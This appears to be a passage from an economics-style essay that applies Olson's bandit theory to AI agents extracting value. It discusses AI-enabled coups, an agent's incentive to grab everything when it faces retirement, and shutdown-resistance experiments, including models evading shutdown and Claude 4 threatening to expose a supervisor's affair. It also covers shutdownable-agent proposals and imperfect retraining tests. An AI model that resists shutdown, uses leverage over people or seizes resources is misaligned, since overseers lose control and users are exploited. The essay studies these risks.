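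A platform has the largest stake if it also earns fees from honest trade. Suppose these fees come to 20 percent of output and do not discourage customers, who think the service is worth the price. If the platform runs the only bot, which takes the share T, the platform receives 100 × (T + 0.2) × (1 − T) units. This is highest when T is 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for a bot whose owner earns no fees. The platform's horizon still matters, because an exchange that expects to close next year has few future fees to protect.

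Several parties often share the proceeds. An operator that must give half of its take to the developer will still choose a rate of 50 percent, because its half is largest when the total is largest. But it will spend less on protecting customers, because it pays the full cost and keeps only a quarter of any added output. It stops when the last unit it spends adds four units of output, whereas an operator that kept its whole take would continue until the last unit added only two.

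### One developer, many agents

A developer could turn all its agents into one extractor by giving them a common purpose. No agent would have to defeat another, and the dominant controller would be a person or a company. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a single person could control an army of AI agents, because agents can be copied without limit given enough computing power. *Extreme power concentration*, also from 80,000 Hours, says that whoever chooses the goals of widely used AI systems could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

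*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without effective oversight, they could gradually use it to gather power for themselves. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom may expose the plot. If each of 100 people had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, it would stay secret only 13 percent of the time. With five people, it would stay secret 90 percent of the time. Agents that follow orders would remove the need for so many conspirators, much as they would let a pharaoh do without generals he could not trust.

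A small lead may also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers growth that keeps speeding up. Suppose one company's power doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months, the leader has twice the rival's power. Four and a half months later, it has nearly five times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company could turn this temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody yet uses.

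*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, argues that strong hacking ability reduces the number of people needed to cause political disruption. It also predicts that competitors, and eventually openly available models, will catch up, which makes consolidation less certain. Five people at one company might seize control if only they had this ability, but if any five people could get it, many groups could cause damage and none could easily keep the others out. Those groups would be more like the roving bandit White Wolf than like a king.

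A human controller might not stay in control either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup makes it easier for the AI to take power. It would then use the proceeds for its own goal, and its time horizon would replace the human's.

These are all possible events, and the scenarios don't give a good estimate of how likely they are. They also involve far more power than Olson's theory requires. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* is about an enduring and severe loss of power by most of the world's people, but a company could control all extraction on one exchange without causing anything close to that.

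### Retirement as insecure tenure

For an agent that serves its own goal, being retrained or retired is like a ruler losing the throne. If the chance of this in any period is h, the agent's effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h).

In the earlier example, restraint required a discount factor of at least 0.67. With a δ of 0.95, the agent therefore gains more from restraint only while h is below about 30 percent. If the agent could seize 300 units instead of 100, h would have to be below about 6 percent.

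AI models are often in service for only a short time. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, 22 months later. An average life of 22 months corresponds to a constant retirement risk of about 4.5 percent a month, or 43 percent a year. If customers took a year to leave after a grab, an agent with this risk would do better to take everything. If they left within a month, its effective discount factor would be about 0.95 per month, which is easily high enough to make restraint the better choice.

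Developers may also announce an agent's retirement date in advance. An agent that knows the date has no reason to limit what it takes in its last period. The kings in Borah's experiment who took little until the final round were in the same position.

A developer could instead make retraining depend on what the agent does. If the developer always retrained an agent after a grab and never otherwise, restraint would be worth 800 units to the agent and a grab 100. Routine replacement weakens this threat. Even with the threat, the agent would still grab if the chance of losing its position anyway were above about 37 percent. The threat raises that threshold only from 30 to 37 percent because an agent that has just ruined its victims has little income left to lose.

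None of this makes an operator less patient. An operator that replaces a model is like a king who hires a new tax collector. The relevant h is the operator's own risk of losing the customers, for example through bankruptcy, a lawsuit or a ban from the exchange.

### Successors that keep the goal

An agent facing replacement may still care about the next harvest if its successor will use it for the same goal, much as a king may care about his heir's income. If q is the chance that the successor keeps the goal, the risk of losing the harvest falls from h to h(1 − q). Even an agent certain to be replaced every period would limit what it takes if it were at least 70 percent confident that its successor would keep the goal. This works only if the agent cares about the result, such as money in a particular account, and not about being in charge.

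Olson saw another advantage in hereditary rule. An absolute ruler cannot allow anyone else the independent power to choose the next ruler, because they could also use that power to remove him. Dictatorships are therefore prone to succession crises, which a widely accepted heir makes less likely.

The developer of an AI agent normally has this power, since it decides when to train a new version and when to switch over. An orderly change from one version to the next is a sign that someone else is in charge, so an agent in that position is not an autocrat in Olson's sense, however much it takes.

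The power to retrain an agent also makes its promises less believable. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Thompson suggests that a superintelligent extractor might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax schedule or a hard limit on its share, because people produce more when they trust the limit. But even if an agent sincerely promised to take no more than 20 percent, its developer could retrain it to take more a month later, so users would need a promise from whoever controls the training.

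Frequent replacement does not have to destroy this trust. Olson observed that democratic leaders may hold office for less time than the typical autocrat, yet people in secure democracies sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. They expect courts to enforce their rights no matter who is in office. Users could rely on a platform that changed its model every six months if an independent body enforced the same limit on every version.

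### Would agents fight to keep their place?

An agent that expects to lose its position could also try to keep it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to continue between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A clear instruction to comply with the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

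Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that better explanations eliminated resistance in three leading models. In one explanation, the researchers told the models how to shut themselves down. In another, they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence that models resist when both the request and its reason are clear.

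If these models wanted to keep their positions, news of a replacement should have made them resist more. They seem to have been trying to finish their task. But Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown, so these results are not entirely reassuring. Olson's theory is about rulers who have a valuable domain to lose, and none of these tests gave a model such a domain.

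In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to make agents accept shutdown even if they have bad goals. A developer would train the agent to prefer one outcome to another only when it would be shut down at the same time in both. For example, an agent that makes paperclips would prefer making five before being shut down after two days to making four in the same time. It would have no preference between either of these and making a hundred before being shut down after three days.

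In one of Thornley's examples, resisting shutdown means the agent makes one fewer paperclip but raises its chance of working a second day from 10 to 90 percent. An ordinary paperclip maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one paperclip rather than none over one day, and three rather than two over two days. Allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons, so the agent does not resist.

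The argument works only if the agent has to give something up to resist, which Thornley thinks is true in almost all situations. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in this way with good results. Thorstad objects that technical solutions of this general kind carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse.

### The dispute over short-sighted agents

Thompson counts Thornley among those who want to give AI systems short-term interests, and warns that this could backfire because an ASI that ignores the long run has no reason to tax people when it could take everything. The warning is correct for an agent with a very low discount factor, but Thornley's agents don't fit that description very well.

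Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, these agents maximise their expected gains as though they could not affect when they are shut down. A person who was certain that nothing could change the date of their death would not pay for a treatment that promised only to postpone it, but might still save for old age. Similarly, one of Thornley's agents will give up a dollar for its user now to gain three later.

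Thompson's choice between a grab and a steady tax can serve as a test. With the earlier numbers and no other discounting, an extractor's total take depends on how many periods pass before shutdown.

| Periods before shutdown | Total from a grab | Total from taxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 130 | 160 |
| 5 | 140 | 200 |
| 6 | 150 | 240 |

An agent trained to give all six lengths equal weight would add up each column and choose to tax, because taxing totals 840 and the grab 750. If it considered only the first four lengths, it would choose the grab, which totals 460 against 400 for taxing. According to Thornley, developers can choose the weights, so they can make an agent that is indifferent to shutdown act as if it expected a long life or a short one.

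Thompson's concern has more force in another of Thornley's examples. An agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. The chance of shutdown is 1 percent if it works and 99 percent if it steals. If it avoids shutdown, it earns another $100 either way. An agent that maximised expected earnings would work, since working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. Thornley's agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working if it is shut down and $1 more if it isn't.

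Such an agent does not hold back to protect its position, so threatening to retrain it after a grab would not deter it. Fines might, because they reduce what it earns however long it runs. Thornley similarly argues that a robot of this kind would wait for a gap in traffic, because a collision would stop it from working but would not count as shutdown.

Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a drawback but thinks people could correct it. After the theft, they could shut the agent down and train it to care about breaking the law as well as money. If that lowered the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent would work instead of stealing. They could repeat this for each new kind of bad behaviour, because the agent would let them.

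Thompson and Thornley therefore disagree mainly because they start from different situations. Thompson warns about an ASI too strong for people to punish. Thornley assumes that training has made the agent accept shutdown, so people can still stop it. If that training works, a theft is an error people can fix, but an agent that does not fear for its future is more dangerous than one that does when people have no working controls.

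Working controls help only if someone wants to use them, and an operator who keeps the stolen $2 may be slow to shut the agent down. An agent's indifference to shutdown is therefore safest when the person who can stop the agent does not profit from what it takes.

### Taking over a rival's agents

A warlord who defeated a rival's army could try to recruit the survivors, but they might desert. A controller that gains full access to a rival's AI agents can retrain them to serve its own goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that cyber-attacks on automated armies would be especially attractive because the attacker could take control of the weapons as well as disable them.

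Converting defeated agents would make consolidation more likely, because each victory would leave the winner stronger for the next fight. Suppose two extractors can each put 10 units of effort into fighting and a third can put in 12. One of the weaker extractors defeats the other and then faces the third, with decisiveness of 3. If it destroyed the defeated side's agents, it still fights with 10 units and has a 37 percent chance of winning. If it converted them all, it fights with 20 units and has an 82 percent chance.

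The difficult part of converting a rival's agents is getting access to the model. An operator usually rents a model that stays on the developer's computers, so driving the operator out of business does not give the winner the model. Buying the developer would, along with its staff and customers. Companies may therefore convert rivals' agents more often through ordinary mergers than through attacks.

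Captured agents could also put their new controller at risk. 80,000 Hours warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI system seems to serve society but actually serves one person or a small group. A controller that took over such agents without detecting the loyalty and training it away would be letting someone else's agents into its own domain.

### Changing what an extractor wants

Feng's subjects could resist him, flee or hope for a better warlord, but they had no way to change what he wanted. People can try to change an AI agent's goals by retraining it. This may take far fewer people than a revolt, which Olson thought large groups could rarely organise. A small team at a developer can retrain a model without organising its millions of users, but the same team could also retrain it to serve their own interests.

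Training does not reliably give an agent a particular aim. Thornley gives four reasons: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check which lesson it learned, and it might start working against its developers partway through training. Results from 2026 also show that training can be uneven. Tran and Yu's small model learned to enforce high prices in only four of nine training runs, and the principles that favoured humans on Chassang's farms weakened over time.

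The number of extractors affects how much these failures matter. Suppose retraining stops four in nine agents from extracting, and a safety test approves all of those agents but also one in five of the agents that still extract. On average, the test would approve five of every nine retrained agents, and one of those five would still extract.

If 1,000 operators each retrained an agent and used only approved ones, about 200 would still be extracting. In the straight-line example, where they share the same users, those 200 would take 99.5 percent, hardly less than the 99.9 percent that 1,000 would take, because they take what the others give up. If a single controller retrained the one model it used everywhere, there would be an 80 percent chance that extraction stopped completely and a 20 percent chance that it continued at 50 percent.

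This is a stronger reason to prefer a single extractor than Olson's own, but only if someone can make the controller retrain its model. A controller that keeps the proceeds has little reason to retrain it voluntarily. Today a court or regulator could order a company to change its model or stop using it. But Olson defined an autocrat as a ruler who can overrule every judge, and a controller with that much power could ignore such an order.
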